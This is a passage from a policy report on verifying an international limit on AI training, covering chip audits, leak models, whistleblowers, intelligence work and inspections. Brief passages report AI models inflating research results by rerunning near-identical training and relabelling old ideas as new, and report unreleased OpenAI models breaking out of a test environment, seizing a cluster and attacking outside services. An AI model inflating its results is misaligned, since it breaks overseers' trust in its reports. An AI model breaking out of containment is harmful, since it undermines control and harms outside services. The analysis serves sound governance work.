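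The scheme covers work that uses thousands of chips for months. It would suit a ceiling near today's frontier much better than the ceiling in the MIRI draft, which 320 chips could exceed in 90 days.

### How inspectors could check the work

In most proposals, the state first reports what its chips have done. Dean and Larsen describe a version for AI companies, in which each company would record every job its chips ran, with the hours used, the type of chip, the person responsible and the data or model involved. The company would then publish totals for research, customer use and other purposes, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen want companies to use this system to show that they have moved chips away from research that makes AI more capable.

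An auditor can test such records by rerunning a random piece of a declared job on chips that both sides trust and comparing the results. If the state invented the job, the results should not match. But AI chips often give slightly different answers to the same calculation, and a cheating state could exploit any tolerance the auditor allowed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a July workshop describes a solution by Naci Cankaya, who found that most of the variation comes from how a developer arranges the hardware and software. With a record of those details, an auditor can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

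Repeating the declared jobs doesn't reveal any that the state left out. For that, inspectors could count the hours that all the chips were running and calculate how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip per hour × expected utilisation)

Suppose a state says that 10,000 H100s spent 30 days on a job of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, which an efficient operator might achieve, the job would have needed only about 4.2 million, leaving about 3 million unexplained. The state might have used them for a secret job, or it might have run the declared job inefficiently, at about 23% utilisation. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the equipment, so inspectors would often face this doubt.

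Power meters and other sensors could help show whether chips are being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari, in another of the workshop papers, built a program that detects training from a chip's use of power and memory, without reading the data on it. Reinforcement learning could be harder to recognise, since most of its chip time goes on inference, which the state would also be doing for legitimate reasons.

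Inspectors could also record the data passing between servers, or all the data entering and leaving a building. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for monitoring the data that enters and leaves. For each piece of data, it sends auditors a short code calculated from the contents without revealing them. The auditors can later ask the owner to produce the data and check that it gives the same code. A state that trained a secret model would then have trouble getting the finished model out of the building unnoticed.

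The most direct method is to have the chips record their own work and sign the records with a secret key. Some chips already have security features that could support this, but researchers have often broken similar ones. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security chip that had a high official rating. The United States and China would also have to trust records from each other's chips. Secure replacements would be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

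All these methods have to protect secrets as well as expose cheating, because a rival would like to steal the model, the data and the code. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and letting only a very small amount of information leave it, such as whether the work passed. AI agents might eventually carry out the audits. They could follow up anything suspicious, as a human would, and the two sides could erase the agents' memory afterwards.

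### How ready the checks are

As of late 2026, most of these methods are research prototypes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think cheats could get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress, though interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner.

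The field is growing from a small base. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to work on ways for outsiders to check AI systems without full access. Naci Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a meeting of about 40 people on treaty verification as the first of its kind. The field has received fairly little funding. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main designs, a tamper-proof device attached to AI chips.

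The July workshop papers show real progress, especially in reproducing a model's outputs. But a method that works in a laboratory also has to work against a government that has studied it and owns the data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report says that indirect checks are difficult to make robust against cheating, and that better algorithms and distributed training are likely to make this harder.

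Rushing out unfinished methods of slowing AI training might achieve very little. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* singles out three measures for further work: reliable proof of how chips use their time and memory, frequent wiping of that memory, and highly accurate repetition of their outputs. Wiping the memory could interrupt training, which builds on its earlier results, but still let people use finished models. The essay predicts that training "would hardly slow at all" without the three measures, and that even with them, an AI system able to invent new algorithms might find a way around them.

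### What a 6% error could hide

Even good checks would leave some chip time unexplained. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their system is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

If a country declared 10 million H100-equivalents, a 6% error would leave 600,000 unaccounted for, more than the 500,000 at the top of the MIRI researcher's range for hidden chips. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least twice as much as the largest training runs of 2026 probably used.

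A state might not be able to use all of this. If the 10 million chips were in 100 data centres and the state took 6% of each, it would have 100 groups of 6,000 chips. By Epoch AI's rule, training across that many sites would reduce the useful total to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is still a frontier-sized run, though the state would also need computing for experiments. The state would also have to stay within the error at every site, without knowing exactly how much the inspectors could see.

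Inspectors' errors matter more when they are repeated at every site. If inspectors made independent errors of about 6% at each of the 100 sites, some too high and some too low, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would be off by around 0.6%, or 60,000 chips. But if they underestimated how efficiently the state could run its chips, they would make the same error at every site, and the errors would add up.

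Six per cent is also probably optimistic for a treaty, because Dean and Larsen wrote their proposal for audits of companies. A government can punish a company for false reports, and employees can go to the authorities, but in a secret state programme the government itself would be giving the orders.

The same percentage error becomes more dangerous as the number of chips grows, because it leaves more of them unexplained. To leave at most 50,000 chips unexplained in a country with 10 million, inspectors would need an error of no more than 0.5%. With 100 million chips, they would need an error of no more than 0.05%.

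A state could also combine the two routes, using some unexplained time in known data centres and some scattered chips elsewhere, with each part too small to raise an alarm. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest making each check sensitive to violations half as large as those the agreement is meant to prevent.

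## People, know-how and leaks

A secret programme would need researchers to design the training and engineers to keep a large cluster running, as well as builders, suppliers and guards. Most of the builders and guards could do their jobs without knowing what the chips were for. The researchers and engineers would be hard to deceive, because anyone who knows how many chips a run uses and for how long can work out whether it exceeds the ceiling.

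### How many experts there are

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work on a frontier model into engineering (including writing the code and overseeing the training) and research. Epoch AI has split a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks. A secret programme could skip some of them, but it would still need people with a wide range of skills.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They report that it is commonly believed that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Many more people have related skills. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for relevant hardware companies, and at least several million have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

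A researcher on MIRI's governance team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, its algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate, but calls this an uncertain gut estimate. If better algorithms now cut the computing needed for the same result threefold each year, a third of that rate, compounded, would be about 1.4-fold a year. Over four years, the computing needed would fall about fourfold instead of 81-fold. A state that had to make its own discoveries without these people would still improve its models, but slowly.

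At a reasonable guess, a few hundred researchers and engineers would have to know the purpose of a single site with 100,000 chips. Repairs might take a few dozen technicians. Several thousand other people might build, supply and guard the site, and most of them could believe it was a factory or an ordinary military computing centre. A larger programme that was careless with information might reveal its purpose to 20,000 people.

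### When researchers drop out of sight

AI researchers usually leave a public record of papers, conference talks, shared code and employers. If several hundred of them moved to a secret project, many of these records would stop at about the same time. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and suspected that the United States was working on a bomb. A rival could look for a similar gap in AI by tracking the publications, travel and job changes of a few thousand people.

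One researcher who stops publishing would be weak evidence of a secret programme. Suppose a country has 2,000 frontier researchers, and 200 of them stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons, such as a new job. If a secret programme recruits another 300 in one year, the number who stop rises to 500. A rival would probably notice the increase, but there would still be a 40% chance that any one of the 500 had stopped for an ordinary reason. Investigators would then have to check individuals. If someone had joined a bank, for example, their employer and colleagues could confirm it.

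The agreement's terms would affect how much inspectors could learn from an expert's decision to stop publishing. Under Plan A, all AI research is public, so an expert who stopped publishing would stand out. The MIRI draft bans much of this research, so thousands of people would stop publishing at once, and inspectors would have to find out what they were doing instead. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers. MIRI's governance team has also suggested placing auditors inside the companies that used to do frontier research. The American nuclear regulator similarly keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

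A state could avoid a sudden silence among its researchers by recruiting gradually, hiring recent graduates with no public record, or leaving well-known researchers in their jobs and using only part of their time. These precautions would slow the work. Frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a rival would also have to tell state secrecy apart from ordinary commercial secrecy.

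### Starting from other people's work

A state would not need to make every discovery itself. Meta and DeepSeek have published their models' parameters and detailed accounts of how they trained them. A secret programme could download such a model and train it further, and would then have little need for a pre-training team. It could also steal a better model. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American agencies to agree on security guidelines that protect models from theft. It also wants them to help companies counter distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

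A stolen model would save a state years of work, but it would come without the experience of the people who made it. They know which experiments failed and how to spot a training run that is going wrong. To go beyond the stolen model, the state would need to acquire or develop some of that knowledge.

Developers can create new methods with few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original paper for each innovation to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations needed no more computing speed than eight H100s provide, and about two-thirds needed less than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts under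 the MIRI draft.

The catalogue includes the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with less than a tenth the speed of a single H100. At the other extreme, developing ZeRO, a method that spreads a model's training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s, although the tests were so short that they used negligible total FLOP.

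Given these figures, a state could probably separate its researchers from its large training site. A dozen people with 16 chips could develop new methods in an ordinary office, and most of them would never have to visit the training site. Satellites and power meters would not detect such an office.

But the two-thirds figure understates how much computing research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out many failures and much of the later testing on larger models. The catalogue also excludes post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI. It counts each innovation once, however useful, so the third that needed more chips could include some of the most valuable. The FLOP needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount of computing. If the trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would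 take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The MIRI draft includes measures meant to make the later testing difficult. Inspectors would check that every declared run above 10²² FLOP used only methods on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. A state could still test new methods on hidden chips, but would then have fewer left for training.

### Using AI in place of researchers

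A programme could also need fewer people if AI systems did more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of this work AI does. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff and AI shared the work, and a separate Claude model rated each type of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" a task if it could do most of it from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured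 work fully autonomously, but more than 90% of it involved at least close collaboration between people and AI.

If a programme could hand 26% of its work to AI without supervision, it would need 370 people instead of 500, a useful but modest saving. Another estimate comes from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI. If a programme could use all of the gain from AI to employ fewer people rather than to work faster, about 280 people could do the work of 500. METR's range for the overall speed-up, 1.1 to 2.9 times, implies a staff of between about 200 and 460.

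Neither calculation is reliable. METR measured how fast models improved, which depends on chips and data as well as staff. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times with models from other laboratories included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

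AI did much worse in a direct test of its ability to invent a method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each and asked them to devise a new post-training technique. It then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment because it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

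Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and by presenting existing ideas as new. An expert able to recognise this would have to check every result. A programme that used hundreds of AI systems as researchers might therefore still depend on a small group of very good human researchers.

The newsletter article *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports a similar pattern in two case studies. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results.

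These findings fit Anthropic's 26%, because much of the work in an AI company is engineering rather than invention. In late 2026 AI seems much better at replacing engineers than at replacing the few hundred researchers who matter most. That would help a state that planned to copy known methods more than one that wanted to discover new ones, though this may soon change. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. IFP cites estimates by leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate the research by 2028, and a simple METR forecast that it will do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. Watching human experts could therefore become much less useful well before the end of an agreement meant to last until 2040.

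With fewer human staff, fewer people could leak, but AI agents could also expose a programme. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's clusters and attacked outside services. A similar incident at a secret site could reveal the site to the victims. The state could reduce this risk by disconnecting the site from the internet, but small sites that trained together would need the connection.

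### How long a group can keep a secret

A simple model shows how the number of people affects the chance of a leak. Suppose that *n* people know the secret and each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. If one person's behaviour doesn't affect another's, then

chance that the secret survives for *t* years = (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

With ten people and a 1% chance each per year, for example, the secret has about a 60% chance of lasting five years.

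A realistic value for *p* is hard to find. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it from three American secrets that were exposed. For each one, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest *p* consistent with that assumption.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly chance per person |
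|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The next table shows the formula's results for the lowest and highest of these values, in programmes where 500 or 20,000 people know the secret.

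| People who know | Yearly chance per person | Secret after 1 year | Secret after 5 years | Secret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.1 in a million | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |
| 500 | 245 in a million | 88% | 54% | 29% |
| 20,000 | 4.1 in a million | 92% | 66% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 245 in a million | 0.7% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

At the higher value, a secret shared by 20,000 people would have an even chance of leaking within about seven weeks, while one shared by 500 would take five to six years to reach those odds. At the lower value, the secret shared by 500 would take more than 300 years, which is hard to believe of any group. Grimes used the lower value in the main calculations to be generous to the conspirators. Even so, no more than about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure.

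The science writer Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that three cases are very few and that the numbers of people involved are guesses. The 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire workforce, although perhaps only hundreds, or even tens, knew about the programme. If 300 knew, the same method would give a *p* of about 409 in a million, and a group of 500 would have only a 36% chance of keeping its secret for five years.

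Robbins also objects that the data exclude secrets that never came out. This error works in the opposite direction, because a sample of only failures makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but expects the true leak rate for most conspiracies to be higher than his lowest estimate, because he assumed such generous numbers of people. That seems right for the PRISM figure, but nobody knows how many secret programmes of a similar size have stayed hidden.

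There was also a mathematical error, fixed in Grimes's *Correction* (2016), that made the chance of past exposure fall as members of a group died. It didn't affect the tables above, because they cover only groups of constant size. But the corrected formula still caps expected leaks at one a year, so even a secret shared by a million people would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. The simpler formula used here has no such cap. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses essentially the same lowest value of *p*, so it adds no new evidence about how often people leak.

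The model is therefore more useful for comparing programmes than for predicting when one will fail. Cutting the number of people who know from 20,000 to 500 reduces the expected number of leaks 40-fold, whatever the value of *p*. A state would have a strong reason to tell each person as little as possible, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. This makes AI research harder, because people working on data, software and chips often have to solve problems together.

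People who don't know the secret can still help expose it. An electrician might tell a friend about a warehouse with an enormous power supply, which would be enough to make a rival suspicious. The effective number of possible leakers is therefore between the few hundred who understand the programme and the thousands who have seen part of it.

Real people also influence each other. If one engineer resigned in protest, others might follow, but an arrest might frighten everyone else into silence. Someone who believed the programme could cause a catastrophe would have a stronger motive to speak than most people who keep official secrets.

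### Whistleblowers in open and closed societies

A person who wants to expose a secret also needs someone who will listen. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about problems with its forensic tests, but the public did not learn of the problems until 1998. Critics of the Tuskegee study raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. Under an AI agreement, a researcher who complained only to a manager would probably achieve little. Researchers would need a way to contact an international inspectorate directly, and the inspectorate would need enough technical staff to judge their reports.

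Employees of American AI companies have been willing to criticise their employers in public in 2026. IFP reports that more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed the July letter about slowing AI development. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken".

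Speaking to outsiders can also be risky. The Associated Press reported in October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for what the company called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. One reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

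These cases are good evidence that a secret programme inside an ordinary American AI company would leak, but weaker evidence that a classified one would. The government would choose staff for their discretion, and anyone who exposed the programme could go to prison. But similar screening and penalties didn't stop Edward Snowden, a contractor, from revealing PRISM in 2013.

IFP recommends that Congress include whistleblower protections in a wider law on automated AI research. Such a law could protect someone who reported a company, but would help much less if the government itself ran the programme. In that case, it would have to protect people who gave classified information to foreign inspectors, which governments normally treat as a serious crime. An agreement could require each state to exempt people who report violations of the ceiling, though an employee might not trust the state to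 honour the exemption.

In an open society, someone with a secret can also go to a journalist, a legislator or a court. A closed state can censor the press, stop researchers from travelling and punish their families. All three of Grimes's cases are American, so they don't directly show how often people leak in a closed state. If each person's yearly chance of leaking there were a tenth of the FBI figure, 500 people would have a 94% chance of keeping the secret for five years, instead of 54%.

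Inspectors could narrow this gap by interviewing researchers privately outside their own country and offering asylum to those who reported a violation. The offer would have to include their families, because a researcher who was safe abroad might still stay silent to protect children at home. A closed state could refuse to let its most important researchers travel, but inspectors would learn from the refusal whom to ask about.

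## What intelligence services could find out

A factory with more cooling than it should need, a group of researchers who stop publishing and a gap in the chip count could each have an innocent explanation. An intelligence service would try to find out whether the same hidden site explained all three.

An intelligence agency would probably start its search with people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a method in which an agency first lists the individuals and organisations most likely to do forbidden research, then uses informants and intercepted messages to learn what they are doing. Agencies have looked for secret weapons programmes in much the same way. AI research seems harder to find than those programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. But an agency might find a large training site by following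 the researchers.

### What each kind of collection adds

According to 404 Media, Epoch AI may still not know who uses a data centre even after analysing it perfectly. Someone who works at the data centre could reveal this. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre needs hardware vendors, operators and cooling technicians as well as AI researchers. They also expect whistleblowers, since states would probably sign such a strict agreement only if many people were already worried about AI.

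Informants take time to recruit, and intelligence officers may not know what to ask them. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, draws on experience as a CIA case officer, recruiting and managing informants. An officer who knows nothing about chipmaking won't recognise a valuable remark about it, so Mulligan wants every case officer to have basic training in AI. Mulligan also thinks that many potential informants have mixed feelings about their work, and that the dangers of AI would motivate some of them more than national rivalry would.

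Intercepted communications can link people to places. Encryption may hide what two engineers say, but a service can often see that they are in contact, or that the phones of thirty former colleagues all stop transmitting near the same mine. Scher and Thiergart suggest directing this surveillance at AI developers, data centres and chip producers.

Breaking into a computer network could reveal more. A list of running jobs or an order for spare parts might show what a site does and how large it is. A state could keep the site's computers off every outside network, and Mulligan lists information on such systems among the things only human sources can obtain. But the site's builders and suppliers would probably still be online.

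A major intelligence service could use all these methods together. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a years-long operation in which hackers attack an AI project's network, recruiters approach staff at every level, another team tampers with the hardware, and specialists study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. The essay is about theft, but a service that could steal a secret model would also know the model existed.

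Payments leave evidence too. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracing purchases of chips, raw materials and other data-centre components, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds chip rentals and hiring. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a forum post, proposes borrowing from banks' anti-money-laundering systems, which look for links between transactions that seem harmless individually. The proposed system would connect building permits, electricity and water use, job advertisements and satellite images. Most of the sources the post lists are American public records, so the system would work much better against an American company than against a Chinese state project that paid through its own firms.

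Intelligence services can use chip accounting to estimate how large a site to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. It is hard to estimate from public information how small a site intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

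An agreement can protect some of this intelligence gathering. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to use its own satellites and other technical means to check on the other, and banned interference with those means. None of these treaties protected informants, whom a state would still treat as traitors.

### What the United States and China know about each other

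Intelligence services hide their current successes, so the public record consists largely of failures and old operations.

Newspapers reported in 2014, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. Similar access today would be very useful for counting Huawei's AI chips, but the company has had more than a decade to improve its security.

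American human intelligence in China has had at least one disaster. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. The agency's director said in 2023 that it had made progress in rebuilding. Outside experts missed China's large nuclear expansion, and in May 2026 the War on the Rocks podcast *Thinking the Unthinkable with Ankit Panda* devoted an episode to why.

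China has spied successfully on the United States. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records on about 22 million people, including many who had applied for security clearances. Such files could help China identify the staff of a classified AI project. Commercial laboratories are easier targets. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a finding that their security had improved but remained "completely inadequate" against attacks by states. According to Lawfare, more than 90% of public data centres also rent space to several companies at once, so an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant.

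A secret American programme would probably use a better-protected site. A RAND Corporation study's lead author told AI Frontiers that a national AI project would need the highest of the American research organisation's security levels to withstand a rival like China. According to IFP, no commercial AI data centre is close to that level. On the public evidence, China would have a good chance of discovering an American programme that relied on ordinary companies. It is less clear whether the United States could discover a Chinese one.

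IFP wants American agencies to prepare for that task. The NSA, CIA and FBI would assign people to collect information on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, chip companies and the firms that run the laboratories' computer systems. These staff would work in one organisation under common leadership, and analysts across the agencies would see all the raw intercepts and informants' reports on Chinese technology. Outside AI specialists would help interpret this material. The analysts would mainly produce warnings that Chinese AI posed an imminent risk or that China was breaking a commitment.

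IFP also recommends that the agencies learn where foreign rivals have large numbers of chips and how they are using them, through informants, intercepts, visible and infrared satellite images, and chip accounting. It compares this with the way American agencies track nuclear material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Governments may strike a deal before equipment for checking chips is ready, and would then depend heavily on intelligence. The recommendations suggest that present efforts fall short, though outsiders can't know how much the agencies already do in secret.

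### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial sites, one of which hides a data centre. Analysts have a test that flags 90% of hidden data centres but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sites. The test would flag about 100 ordinary sites and have a 90% chance of flagging the one with the data centre, so any one flagged site would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

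A second clue of the same quality, such as an informant's report, would change this dramatically if it were independent of the first. Here, independence means that an ordinary site that sets off one false alarm is no more likely than any other ordinary site to set off the second. Each clue then multiplies the odds:

odds after a clue = odds before it × (chance of the clue at a hidden site ÷ chance of the clue at an ordinary site)

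For this test the multiplier is 90% ÷ 1%, or 90.

| Independent clues required | Expected false alarms | Chance that the real site shows them all | Chance that a site with them all is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

On the scale that American analysts use, 45% counts as a "roughly even chance" and 95% to 99% as "almost certain". Requiring more clues makes analysts more likely to miss the real site. If they required three, they would miss it 27% of the time.

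The example assumes that a hidden site exists. If analysts instead put the chance of that at 10%, a site with two clues would have about a 7% chance of being the hidden one, and a site with three about 88%. A service that already suspects a state therefore needs less evidence to reach a confident judgement, and may be easier to mislead.

Clues are often less independent than they look. An aluminium smelter has a large substation, gives off a lot of heat and buys transformers, so one that looks suspicious in images may also look suspicious in purchase records. If half of the ordinary sites with the first clue also had the second, there would be 50 false alarms instead of one, and a site with both clues would have only a 1.6% chance of being a secret training site.

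Deliberate deception could do the same damage. A state that understood the tests could make 50 ordinary factories show both suspicious signs. It could also defeat several tests at once with a cover story that plausibly explained the real site's power, heat and purchases. If the story cut each test's chance of catching the site from 90% to 30%, two independent tests would both catch it only 9% of the time. If an analyst who believed the story about the power also tended to believe it about the purchases, the tests would fail together.

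Several reports may also come from the same person. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mostly on one informant, known as Curveball, who had made up his account. Analysts should therefore look for a second clue that neither the accused state nor the first source controls. The Federation of American Scientists values satellite images as independent support for published lists of data centres. Nvidia's sales records could provide a similar check on Chinese sites that use its chips.

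### Knowing without being able to prove it

A government that is almost certain of a violation may be unable to prove it without exposing its source. An exposed informant could be executed, and the other side would quickly cut off access gained through a break-in. Losing the source is especially serious if the government needs it to follow the programme afterwards.

Just Security discusses a case from the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. By the American account, the tests had begun in 2008. Russia denied the charge, and the United States withheld many details to protect its sources. NATO's members did not jointly declare a violation until December 2018, about ten years after the first test. A secret AI programme could finish in much less time.

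Allies have reason to be careful about accusations based on another country's intelligence. In February 2003 the American secretary of state told the United Nations as fact that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, which an informant known as Curveball had invented. In early 2022 several allies doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, but those warnings were right. A government that accused a rival of secret AI training would face the same doubts, and few foreign ministers could judge the evidence themselves.

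A wrong accusation could also wreck an agreement that was working. The accused state might expel inspectors, or the accuser might restart its own training or sabotage a steelworks it had mistaken for a training site. If a government made an accusation whenever it was 90% sure, and judged its own certainty correctly, one accusation in ten would still be false.

But waiting for near-certainty weakens the threat that is meant to stop states from cheating. Parshall uses a standard condition from game theory, in which a rational state cheats only if

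chance of getting caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a 50% chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. If the gain is ten times the penalty, the chance has to be at least 91%. A rival that knows about a violation but never acts on it imposes no penalty.

### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not results from seismology. Inspections also gave each side a chance to spy. The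 negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

In the false-alarm example, a single clue flags about 101 sites, which would take 34 years to visit at three inspections a year and 14 years at seven. A second independent clue would cut the list to about two sites, which inspectors could visit within a year at either rate. For an AI agreement, better intelligence could matter more than a few extra inspections.

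Politicians can also use real uncertainty to block an agreement. During the test-ban debate, scientists showed that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Opponents of the ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard such a test would be to carry out and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects the same argument over hidden AI training. Fear of spying would lead states to restrict access, which would leave more doubt, and critics would then have a reason to demand more access. Daley's remedies include joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden, and monitoring systems that let the inspected state check exactly what information left the building.

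Panda and McKeon (2026), both nuclear specialists, argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They accept that this is difficult. The more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for a government to set aside the worst cases, and American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. With AI, the main fears are that a superintelligence escapes control and that a rival crosses an important threshold first.

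The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1.5 million. A government that planned for the top figure might refuse any agreement or secretly build a matching programme. If it planned for the median, it could assess whether that many chips would give China an advantage before anyone noticed, and prepare a response.

Panda and McKeon are right that no agreement can survive if each side treats every gap in its knowledge as evidence of cheating. Their argument is weaker where a single breach could be decisive. A few extra missiles barely matter when both sides already have thousands, but Daley warns that a large enough lead in AI might last. A sensible government would still consider the worst case, but weigh it by how likely it was.

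### What challenge inspections add

If intelligence alone leaves a suspected violation 45% likely, a challenge inspection can settle the question. An inspection can also provide public proof of something a government knows from secret sources. The government could use an informant's tip to choose the site without revealing the informant, and the inspectors would then collect their own evidence.

Parshall calculates how many sites inspectors would need to visit, choosing at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. If the network were a single site among 10,000, they would need to visit 9,500. If the state had scattered its chips over 100 of the 10,000 sites, about 300 visits would be enough.

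The host can slow an inspection. For a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and then up to 108 hours before it has to let them into the site, about five days in all. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Without a firm deadline, delays can last far longer. The IAEA asked in early 2012 to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military site, but its inspectors did not get in until September 2015. By then, satellite images had shown extensive alterations there.

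A five-day delay would matter much more at a small site than at a large one. A site with 1,000 chips has about 125 servers, which a crew could remove overnight. To empty a site with 100,000 chips in five days, the state would have to move about 12,500 servers, or more than 100 an hour, day and night. It would also have to drive about 1,600 tonnes of equipment along roads that satellites might be monitoring. The power and cooling systems would still be there when inspectors arrived. But if the chips were legal and only the work on them was forbidden, operators could delete most of the evidence in much less than five days.

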